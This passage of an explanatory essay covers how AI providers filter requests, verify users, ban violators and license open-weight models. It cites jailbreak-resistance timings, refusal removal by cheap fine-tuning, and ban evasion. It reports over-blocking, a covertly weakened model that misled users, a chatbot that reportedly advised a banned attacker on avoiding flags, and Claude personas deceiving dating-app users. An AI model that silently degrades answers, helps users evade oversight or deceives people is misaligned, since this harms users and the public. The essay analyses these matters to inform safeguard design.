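Cunningham and colleagues measured this overlap on attacks by human testers. Two separate classifiers gave more similar scores than a classifier and a probe did, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Pairing a classifier with a probe therefore stopped more attacks than pairing two classifiers. A provider may gain more from adding a different kind of filter than from adding another of the same kind.

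Since no filter is perfect, a useful measure is how long skilled people need to defeat it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its testers got past the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

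In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), one of the institute's researchers, reported that getting past the safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. More capable models were not reliably harder to break, as capability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the gains to companies' engineering work on their safeguards.

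The gap between five hours and ten minutes shows that companies concentrated on the worst outcomes. A fraudster or harasser faced a much lower barrier than someone seeking a biological weapon. These results predate the Fable models. They also describe trained specialists, so an ordinary user might need far longer or give up. A funded criminal group can still put in seven hours of work.

Disguising a request can also make the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two methods of evasion to difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent with one method and 49 per cent with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter may therefore receive poor instructions, but the difference between the two methods suggests that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

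### When the same request can be innocent or harmful

Some failures involve no disguise. Like the essay request that could come from a student or a teacher, a request to find a program's weaknesses could come from a security engineer or a criminal. Even a better classifier can't tell the two apart if it sees only the content.

In biology, too, a would-be poisoner can present a dangerous task as medical research. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines must grow the germ the vaccine protects against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

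Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and is offered to organisations that have passed a check, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations can apply for Mythos through a security programme or a life sciences programme.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) requires applicants to prove their identity, describe their security work and confirm that they have certain protections in place. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. The programme's three tiers are Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can get only Defense Access. Anthropic works with the US government to review in depth every organisation that applies for Specialized Access.

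Approved users remain bound by the full usage policy, and Anthropic can narrow or withdraw their access. They may use the model on their own organisation's code, but need separate approval before doing security work for customers. In a September 2026 letter about the programme, Anthropic (2026) said it would continue to block ransomware development for all users, and that approved users could report other blocks as suspected false positives.

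OpenAI has similar programmes. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it described a special access programme that gave vetted life science institutions a less restricted model. In February 2026 it introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, in which security professionals verify their identity to get fewer interruptions.

Verifying who someone is gives only indirect evidence of what they will do. An employee of an approved firm could misuse the access, or someone could steal the firm's login. Partly for this reason, Anthropic requires stronger login protection, and it normally keeps participants' data to look for misuse. But it has exempted some organisations from data retention for its strongest models, and for now they can use the programme without it. For these organisations, Anthropic applies looser filters and also has less data to review afterwards.

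The checks also exclude people with good reasons to apply. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, the risk that a government could compel it to share its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A capable researcher may be rejected because of the country they work in or because they have no institution. Large American companies will find the process easier, so the programmes could widen the gap between well-protected organisations and everyone else.

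### The cost of blocking too much

The main objection to strong filters is that they burden many honest users to stop a few dishonest ones. Anthropic's account of Fable 5 partly supports this objection. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would also block people who only wanted to understand a lab result. Its launch announcement conceded that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal".

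Anthropic defends starting with a broad filter by saying the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. It narrowed the filter once the model was in use. In August 2026 the retrained biology classifier handed about 85 per cent fewer requests to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms or schoolwork then mostly went through, but Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

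Whether a broad filter is justified depends on how the two possible mistakes compare. Let p be the chance that a request is malicious, H the harm from answering a malicious request and B the harm from blocking an innocent one. Blocking is then the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × B

If H is a million times B, as it might be for a weapon that could cause an epidemic, blocking is justified even when only one request in a million is malicious. For an insulting poem, H is small, so the same filter would be unreasonable. Critics of over-blocking can accept this calculation and still argue that companies underestimate B. Refusing to answer a drug researcher's question might delay a treatment, and patients would suffer from the delay without ever knowing about it.

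An average refusal rate can hide much higher rates in particular professions. If a service handles 10 million requests a day, a rate of 0.05 per cent means 5,000 daily refusals, and these may fall mostly on a few groups, such as virologists. Providers could reveal this by publishing rates for the fields their filters target as well as for all traffic.

Anthropic still accepts some blocking of harmless requests where it considers the danger high. According to its system card for Fable 5.1, it used a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, and the classifiers will still block some harmless requests. The card reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent blocks than with the less capable Opus 5.

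### Limits that users could not see

A user who runs into a visible block can rephrase the request, complain or switch to another product. When Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, one of its safeguards took away these options by deliberately weakening the model's help with developing advanced AI models without telling the user. The 319-page system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed this safeguard.

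The Hacker News discussion thread *System Card* preserves the original paragraph, which gives the design of AI chips and of systems for training large models as examples. Anthropic's terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that a technical safeguard would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.

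Researchers protested within hours. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while undermining others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, worried about the effect on scientists who build AI tools to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

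The next day Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The company also apologised and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restriction entirely (Willison, 2026).

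A serious argument for hidden limits is that a quietly weakened answer doesn't show attackers that their attempt failed, whereas a visible refusal prompts them to try another. But hidden limits also mislead innocent users. An engineer who receives bad code may spend days looking for the fault, and can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Users who know that such a safeguard exists also have reason to doubt good answers. The policy affected a smaller share of traffic than the 0.05 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues' filter refuses, yet it damaged trust far more.

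## How do providers find violators and keep them from returning?

A filter checks requests as they arrive, but a user whose request is blocked can try again. Providers therefore also monitor accounts, so that they can warn, restrict or ban users who commit serious or repeated violations. Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single request shows, such as a week of angry messages about the same person. But it requires the provider to read some private conversations and guess what the users intend.

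### From an automated flag to a ban

OpenAI and Anthropic first look for violations with software, because no company could employ enough people to read everything its users write. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching. Hash-matching turns an uploaded image into a short code and compares it with the codes of known abuse images. It is good at finding known images but can't recognise new ones. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier that detects previously unknown images.

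Users can also report harmful content. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting system by filing 20 reports from the account of a fictitious 13-year-old. The account received one reply in two weeks, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have acted on some of the other reports without replying, but users who get no reply have little reason to report again.

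When OpenAI's software flags an account, a trained reviewer reads the suspicious messages and the surrounding conversation and looks for patterns over time. A description of a shooting may come from a novelist or from someone planning an attack, and the reviewer can often tell which from the earlier messages. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, send it on for closer review or find a violation. OpenAI then chooses a penalty based on the severity of the violation and the user's record. If the violation warrants a ban, the company aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

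OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply. Its staff use fixed criteria to assess the risk of real-world violence, with help from mental health and behavioural experts. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

Anthropic also combines automated detection with human review, at least in serious cases. Users can appeal a ban at either company, but Anthropic requires them to log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. People banned for breaking the usage policy can also log in to export their data, so a mistaken ban need not mean losing their past work.

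### How many bans are mistakes?

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to the July edition of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). This was almost eight times the 1.45 million it had banned in the previous six months. The later total comes to about 63,000 bans a day, so people can't have closely examined more than a fraction of them.

Users filed 398,000 appeals during the same half-year, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, equal to about 11 per cent of appeals and 0.4 per cent of all bans. Neither percentage is the error rate, because most bans were never appealed. If those bans had been mistaken as often as the appealed ones, the total number of mistaken bans would have been about 1.2 million. The real number is probably much lower, because a fraudster with hundreds of disposable accounts has little reason to appeal. But some innocent users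 will have gone to a competitor instead of appealing.

The total is also a poor measure of how many people broke the usage policy. Anthropic bans accounts for other reasons, such as registration from a country it doesn't serve, and it doesn't break the total down by reason. One person or company can also hold thousands of accounts.

Online platforms in the EU reversed 30 per cent of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally, according to the European Commission. Anthropic's lower rate could mean that its bans are more accurate or that its reviewers are harder to persuade. The comparison is loose, since the European figure includes decisions about individual posts. OpenAI's main transparency page, *Trust & transparency*, counts government requests for data and child-safety reports but not bans, appeals or reversals, so readers can't calculate a reversal rate from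 it.

Mistakes that affect many people at once are the easiest to correct. Pulsetic's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) reports that OpenAI wrongly suspended a number of users on 5 June 2026 and restored their accounts in less than three hours. A mistake that affects one person may never attract as much attention. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, posted on OpenAI's forum, Madbaron (2026) complained of losing an account in a mass suspension and then losing the appeal, supposedly before anyone had read it. A support representative replied that the ban had come a day before the mass suspension and that a specialised team had reviewed it manually. Support could not reverse a final appeal decision or start a second review.

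The exchange shows that a user may get only one appeal, though not whether the ban was justified. That limit is serious for somebody who runs a business through the account. An independent second review would help. A company could limit the cost by offering it only to long-standing or paying customers, but that would leave out the people who would be hurt most by losing a free service.

### Why most flags are wrong

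Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, the number OpenAI gave for itself in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. Suppose also that one user in 100,000 is planning serious violence, and that a detector catches 99 per cent of these people and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The last three numbers are invented, and such an accurate detector would be a remarkable achievement. In one week it would produce these results:

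| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users (12,000) | 11,880 | 120 |
| Harmless users (1,199,988,000) | 1,199,988 | 1,198,788,012 |

The share of flags that are right is

11,880 ÷ (11,880 + 1,199,988) ≈ 1 per cent

The detector flags about a hundred harmless people for every dangerous one. Harmless users are so numerous that even a tiny error rate among them produces more flags than all the dangerous users together, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. The share of correct flags falls as dangerous users become rarer. If only one user in a million were dangerous, about one flag in a thousand would be right.

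Improving the detector's 99 per cent catch rate would add at most 120 correct flags, so reducing false positives would help far more. For half of the flags to be correct, the company would have to cut the false positive rate a hundredfold, to 0.001 per cent. It could do this by flagging only the most explicit messages, but it would then miss more people who are vague about their plans.

A ban or police visit based only on such a flag would nearly always target the wrong person, so someone has to review the flags. If each review took five minutes, 1.2 million flags a week would require about 2,500 full-time reviewers. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one may also start to dismiss flags out of habit.

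Even careful reviewers would make many errors. If they recognised 90 per cent of the dangerous people in the pile and wrongly judged 1 per cent of the harmless ones to be dangerous, they would pass on 10,692 dangerous and about 12,000 harmless people. If the company reported all of them, more than half of the police visits would be needless, and over 1,300 dangerous users would still have been missed at one stage or the other.

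Providers can identify dangerous users more accurately if they use evidence beyond a single message. A user who returns to the same target for several days and asks about weapons is much more likely to be dangerous than one who makes a single violent joke. OpenAI says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to detect warning signs across long conversations for this reason. This kind of monitoring reduces privacy, because the company has to analyse more of a person's conversations over a longer time. OpenAI's human reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to user data, which reduces the risk of a leak, but a person who has told a chatbot about an illness or an affair may object to any stranger reading it.

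### The Tumbler Ridge attack

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed their mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then killed five pupils and an educator at the local secondary school and died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. OpenAI's automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether the user had violated the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account. OpenAI did not contact the police because the reviewers did not see "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for a referral.

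Over several days, an OpenAI user described scenarios involving gun violence, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some took the messages as a sign of possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it.

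The attacker then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it did not catch this one. The company found the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

Later reporting made this failure look worse. Vennavally-Rao (2026) recounts in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* that Mark Follman of *Mother Jones* reviewed large parts of the chat history. From the new account, the attacker told ChatGPT what had happened to the old one. The chatbot explained why OpenAI had flagged the earlier messages and reportedly gave advice on avoiding another flag. It sometimes refused to continue, but the attacker got past the refusals. Their last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about school shootings.

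A user who describes their own earlier ban gives the provider about the clearest evidence of ban evasion it can get. OpenAI has not answered Follman's question about whether its systems ever flagged the second account. It says it did not know of the account until after the shooting, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), an article on the victims' families' legal claims. Either OpenAI's systems flagged the account and the review failed, or OpenAI missed both the returning user and the content.

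In the letter, O'Leary promised changes in four areas:

- OpenAI would keep strengthening its criteria for referrals. It had already made them more flexible, so that a user need not have named a target, a weapon and a time. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June 2025.
- It would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, so that a referral reaches the right officers quickly.
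- ChatGPT would do more to calm users in distress and direct them to help in their own area.
- The company would improve its detection of returning users, starting with the most dangerous ones, and periodically reassess how readily its software flags possible violence.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

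A police referral might not have prevented the attack, since local police already knew the attacker. They had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. But this history is also the best argument for a referral, which would have let police consider the violent messages OpenAI knew about together with the guns, a more alarming combination than either fact alone.

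The case also shows a weakness in the old threshold. The attack came eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that nothing was imminent in June 2025. A ban is an odd response to a serious but distant danger, because the company can no longer observe a person whose plans may still be developing. If the company tells no one and doesn't recognise the person when they return, the ban may only make them harder to monitor.

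O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started to refine its criteria several months before the letter, but she did not mention applying the new criteria to old bans. If they were in force before February, reviewing old bans might have brought this account to police attention in time. Rechecking old cases after a rule changes would take much less work than monitoring everyone more closely, at least if the company looked only at accounts it had banned for violence.

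### When should a provider call the police?

In March 2026, a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had noted the places she often visited and said he had bought guns. OpenAI reviewed the conversations and reported him to the FBI, and local police arrested him. According to 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, he pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with two years of electronic monitoring. His lawyer said he had not owned any guns.

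This man had named a victim, a method and a deadline, but the other case was less clear. On 26 September a woman allegedly wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring software picked up the messages, a human team reviewed them and reported her, and deputies arrested her at home. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that she faced a felony charge under a law on written threats of mass shootings. According to the sheriff, she later said she used AI like a "diary".

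If she meant this, she may have written the sentence as someone might in a notebook, without expecting anyone to read it. Anthropic's reviewers could not have known that. They had a named target and a mention of a gun, and if they had waited and been wrong, people might have died. Anthropic's privacy policy allows the company to disclose information to law enforcement when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property".

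Companies have good reasons to hesitate before calling the police, however. OpenAI told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause users and their families. An armed visit to a person in a mental health crisis can itself end badly. People who learn that a chatbot's owner may call the police could also stop telling the chatbot about their violent thoughts, including some whom it might have calmed or persuaded to seek help.

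Providers can take a less drastic step when a user seems distressed but not dangerous to others. In April 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user appeared to need support. This works only for people who have someone to name. It would also be the wrong response to a user who is threatening the relative they named as their contact.

The public mostly hears about referrals that led to an arrest, or about cases where a company made no referral before an attack. Police have no reason to announce a visit to someone who turns out to be harmless. To judge whether a company's threshold for referrals is sensible, outsiders would need to know how many people it reported and how many of them the police considered dangerous. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about referrals, but OpenAI's transparency page doesn't count them. It does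 show that between January and June 2026 governments made 620 requests for non-content data, 146 requests for content and 28 emergency requests.

### Violators who hide behind other accounts

The Tumbler Ridge attacker apparently acted alone and used two accounts. Organised groups can use thousands of accounts, or borrow those of legitimate customers. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes several such operations.

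In one case, criminals broke into companies' software suppliers and stole API keys, the secret codes that identify a customer's program to the provider. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. Their requests would at first have looked to Anthropic like those of the key's owner. Anthropic eventually disrupted the activity. An identity check on new customers would not have helped, because the real customer might have passed it.

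Another operation ran a network of dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were Claude personas posing as real people. Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks. The apps charged users for messages, and human workers handled the video calls because the AI personas could not. A reviewer reading one of these conversations would have seen ordinary role play, since neither the deception nor the charges appeared in it. Anthropic banned the operators' accounts, many of which came through resellers, and passed information to Apple, Google and other AI companies.

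The largest numbers come from distillation, the training of other models on Claude's answers. Anthropic attributed campaigns since February 2026 to seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
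| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic made these attributions itself, and the companies are its competitors. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each account averaged about 860 a day, which a busy programming tool might also reach, so the individual accounts may not have stood out. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to another pool.

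Moonshot sells its own model, Kimi, but over ten days it silently forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Anthropic through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. These customers had broken no rule and did not know that they were using Claude. Their requests included private code and working passwords, which Anthropic knows because it inspected the traffic while investigating. The customers had not agreed to share their data with Anthropic, but without this inspection, perhaps nobody would have told them that Moonshot was forwarding it.

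Influence campaigns rely less on volume. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), published in February, describes bans on both scammers and political operators. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October the company banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign. The Russian operators had set up a front research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators' AI-written comments on social media seem to have attracted little attention.

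The bans ended these operators' access to ChatGPT but could not remove the articles already published or close the research centre. Much of the work was traditional propaganda that did not need AI. The operators could probably continue with another model, though more slowly and with worse results.

### Can providers make it harder to come back?

How much a ban achieves depends on how long a new account survives and how long it takes to get one. If these times are roughly constant, a banned user who always comes back has access for this share of the time:

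time until detection ÷ (time until detection + time needed to return)

A user whose accounts each last ten days and take one day to replace has access 91 per cent of the time (10 ÷ 11). If the provider detects each new account within an hour, access falls to 4 per cent (1 ÷ 25). Even fast detection achieves little against a user with a reserve of ready accounts, who can return almost immediately, so a provider facing organised groups has to find the whole reserve.

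Anthropic links accounts to find violators and keep them from returning. It looks for signs that accounts belong to the same reseller network and tries to trace the activity to an organisation, so that it can act against the whole network. This is much more effective than banning accounts one by one, but a mistake can also harm many more people, because students in a dormitory or employees on one company network can look connected when they are unrelated. A provider could reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence for a ban based on links than for one based on the user's own messages, and by telling users when a link was the reason for their ban.

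Identity checks slow a banned user's return because a person can create any number of email addresses but normally has only one passport. Anthropic can require proof of identity when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it. Most customers therefore never have to show a document, but the provider has to notice something suspicious before it checks anyone. If nothing about the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account looked unusual when it was new, a selective check would not have stopped it.

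Checking every user's identity would close this gap for lone offenders, but the provider or its contractor would then hold identity records that could be linked to people's most private questions, and a leak could be ruinous. Dissidents and people seeking advice about abuse at home have good reasons to stay anonymous, and some people have no valid documents. Organised groups already use false identities and stolen credentials, so the checks would mainly stop less capable violators. Requiring identification seems easier to justify for unusually powerful functions, as in the verification programmes for security and biology work, than for ordinary conversation.

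OpenAI's approval rule for intermediaries addresses misuse by a reseller's customers, whom OpenAI can't see. But secret resellers won't apply, and some hide who owns them. Anthropic found that the Chinese company MiniMax had set up a reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax, apparently to collect other people's exchanges with American models. Approval does little unless the provider checks who controls the applicant and keeps monitoring its traffic. These checks also cost money, and small intermediaries with honest customers may struggle to pass them.

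Companies can also share what they learn. The dating operation used models from several providers for different tasks, so each company saw only part of it. Zhipu's staff tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose protections they considered weaker. When one company improves its defences, some misuse moves to its competitors, and a warning from that company can help them prepare.

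The objections depend on what the companies share. A list of fraudulent websites reveals little about ordinary people, but a shared list of banned individuals would be far more intrusive, and one company's mistake could then shut an innocent person out of every major AI service. If companies exchange names, they should do so only in serious, well-documented cases, and when someone wins an appeal at one company, the others should correct their records.

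Providers can also make the violation less rewarding. Claude now gives a summary of its internal reasoning rather than the full text, so copied transcripts are less useful for training another model. Unlike a ban, this works against users Anthropic has not identified. However, it also prevents honest users from inspecting the full reasoning, for example to find out why an answer went wrong.

### Researchers who break the rules to test them

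Independent researchers attack safeguards to find out whether they work, and to the provider their requests can look exactly like those of someone trying to misuse the model. Anthropic and OpenAI both forbid such tests without permission, so a researcher who doesn't ask first can lose their account in the middle of a study.

*Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), by the scientist Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen, describes how Midjourney banned Southen after he published examples of its image generator reproducing copyrighted film images. He opened another account to continue, and Midjourney banned that one too. Opening the new account was ban evasion by the ordinary definition, although his purpose was to document a fault in the product.

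In the same year, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under a legal safe harbour, the company would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow set rules for disclosing what they find. A technical safe harbour would protect the same people from losing their accounts. Because the company has an interest in suppressing embarrassing results, an independent body, such as a university, would help decide who qualifies, or an independent reviewer would consider appeals from suspended researchers.

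Providers can object that criminals would claim to be researchers if a safe harbour protected researchers. This is a strong reason to reject claims made afterwards without evidence, but a much weaker reason to deny protection to a researcher who registered the project beforehand, used a designated account and reported the results to the company first. The provider could still stop a test that produced dangerous material, and the safe harbour would not cover anyone who used a discovered weakness to cause harm.

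Companies invite outsiders to test their systems, sometimes for large rewards, as Anthropic did with its classifiers. But the company chooses the participants or the questions, and it has less reason to invite a study of its wrongful bans or of how easily banned users return. Outsiders currently depend almost entirely on what companies publish about those two subjects.

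## Do the rules hold once a model can be downloaded?

The provider of a hosted model can filter requests and ban accounts because the model runs on computers the provider controls. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this control by publishing the weights, the billions of trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a suitable computer can then download and run the model, so the developer sees no requests to filter and has no accounts to ban.

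A developer also can't recall a model once people have copied its weights. By contrast, Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in response to US export controls, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

The person running a downloaded model also controls the safeguards around it. Clifford notes that users can often disable filters and system prompts by changing a few lines of code. Refusal training is harder to remove because it is part of the weights, but further training can reverse it. In one study Clifford cites, researchers did this to several of Meta's open-weight Llama models for under 200 dollars. Those models are old now, but the reason it was cheap still applies. The model already has the knowledge, so the further training only has to remove its tendency to refuse.

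Open weights also have large benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can study a model's inner workings. But the same privacy makes it harder to detect people who use a model for fraud.

### How licences try to carry the rules along

A developer that can't monitor how people use its model can still set rules in the model's licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) advocated licences with legally enforceable conditions on how people use software. The best-known family, the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), adds a list of forbidden uses to terms that otherwise resemble an open-source licence.

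Downloadable models are difficult to restrict because they can reach people who have never dealt with the original developer. For example, a hobbyist might retrain a model to write better Catalan and upload the result, a company might build an app on that version, and a customer might use the app for fraud. RAIL licences therefore require anyone who passes on the model, or a modified version of it, to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient. Meta's Llama licence includes a usage policy, and anyone who redistributes the model must supply a copy of the licence. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered earlier versions of its open-weight Gemma models, let people add their own terms to a modified model only if these did not conflict with Google's.

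Most open-weight models carry no written usage restrictions. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. Of the almost 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1 per cent had one that restricted behaviour and 61.5 per cent had an ordinary open-source licence. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at the site's 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. Only 21.2 per cent referred to a usage policy, and 61.4 per cent had permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which allow use for any purpose.

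Some developers publish a usage policy that contradicts their model's permissive licence. Alibaba does this with Qwen, which accounted for 19.2 per cent of the 500 models. Its policy forbids certain uses, but the model pages don't mention the policy, and most Qwen models are licensed under Apache 2.0. Chae and colleagues point out that Apache 2.0 grants broad, unconditional rights and already lists every condition on redistribution, so a court would probably give the licence priority.

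Google has abandoned its usage restrictions for new Gemma models. In April 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, and Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says developers will not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Companies' lawyers already know the Apache licence, which makes the model easier to adopt. How much protection Google gave up depends on how well the old terms worked. Klyman notes that nobody has tested the enforcement of RAIL restrictions in court and that few people are paid to enforce them. He also notes that a clear rule can dissuade users who mean well, and Gemma 4's licence no longer has such a rule.

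To enforce its rules, the developer would also have to learn of a violation. Software can scan public code for signs that a program contains a certain model, but McDuff and colleagues found that tools for checking whether people use a model as its licence allows are "severely lacking". They suggest public channels for reporting violations, and hidden marks in a model or its output that would let a developer trace where the output came from. A mark could show that a fraudulent letter came from Llama, but not who ran the model.

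### Does anyone own the weights?

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so a developer's ability to sue anyone else who misuses its model depends largely on copyright. A copyright owner can attach conditions to the permission to copy. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that the conditions of an open-source software licence could be enforced through copyright.

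Henderson and Lemley think that American copyright law probably doesn't protect a model's weights, for two reasons. Copyright requires a human author, and an automated process sets the weights. Copyright also excludes systems and methods of operation, and weights are arguably a purely functional procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

The best counterargument is that copyright protects compiled software, which is also a string of numbers that people can't read. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody wrote the weights in any form. A developer could also claim copyright in its selection of training data, but gathering whatever is available on the internet takes little creativity. Even if copyright covered the weights, a developer could use it only against breaches of terms closely tied to the right to copy, and a ban on harassment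 might not qualify.

No American precedent has settled the question, but courts and scholars elsewhere have begun to address parts of it. In March 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled on a dispute between Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and a rival app. Douyin had trained a model that turns people's photos and videos into animated characters, and the rival used one with nearly identical structure and parameters. According to National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025), the court protected Douyin under unfair competition law but not under copyright. This helps a developer against a rival that copies its work, but it would do little against a harasser who runs a model the developer gave away, because the harasser isn't competing with anyone.

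In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) agrees that weights fall outside copyright's rules on derivative works because they are functional rather than expressive, but argues that companies have gained exclusive control over what their models learn. A company can maintain that control without copyright as long as it keeps its weights secret, but not once it publishes them.

European courts have considered whether a model's weights contain other people's works. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026) contrasts two rulings. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because there was no evidence that the model had stored any of them. That ruling was under appeal in February 2026. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics, because prompts could reproduce them. On 31 July 2026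 the Munich court ruled again that works memorised in a model on German servers are infringing copies, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*.

These rulings give the developer no rights of its own. They could mean that a songwriter has a better claim against a German site hosting the weights than the company that trained the model has. Henderson and Lemley also doubt that a developer would ever base a claim on memorised material, since that would support the copyright owners who are suing AI companies.

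Without copyright, the developer in the Catalan example could sue the hobbyist for dropping the restrictions if the hobbyist had accepted them. It would probably have no contract claim against the app company or its customer. People regularly re-upload models under different licences. Some developers, including Meta, make people accept the terms before downloading, which is better evidence of consent than a link on the page. But those terms don't bind anyone who gets the file elsewhere.

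### Hosts, cloud companies, app stores and payment firms

Other businesses can still interfere with misuse when someone needs their services to distribute a model or make money from it. Much of the documented action has been against "nudify" apps and websites, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images.

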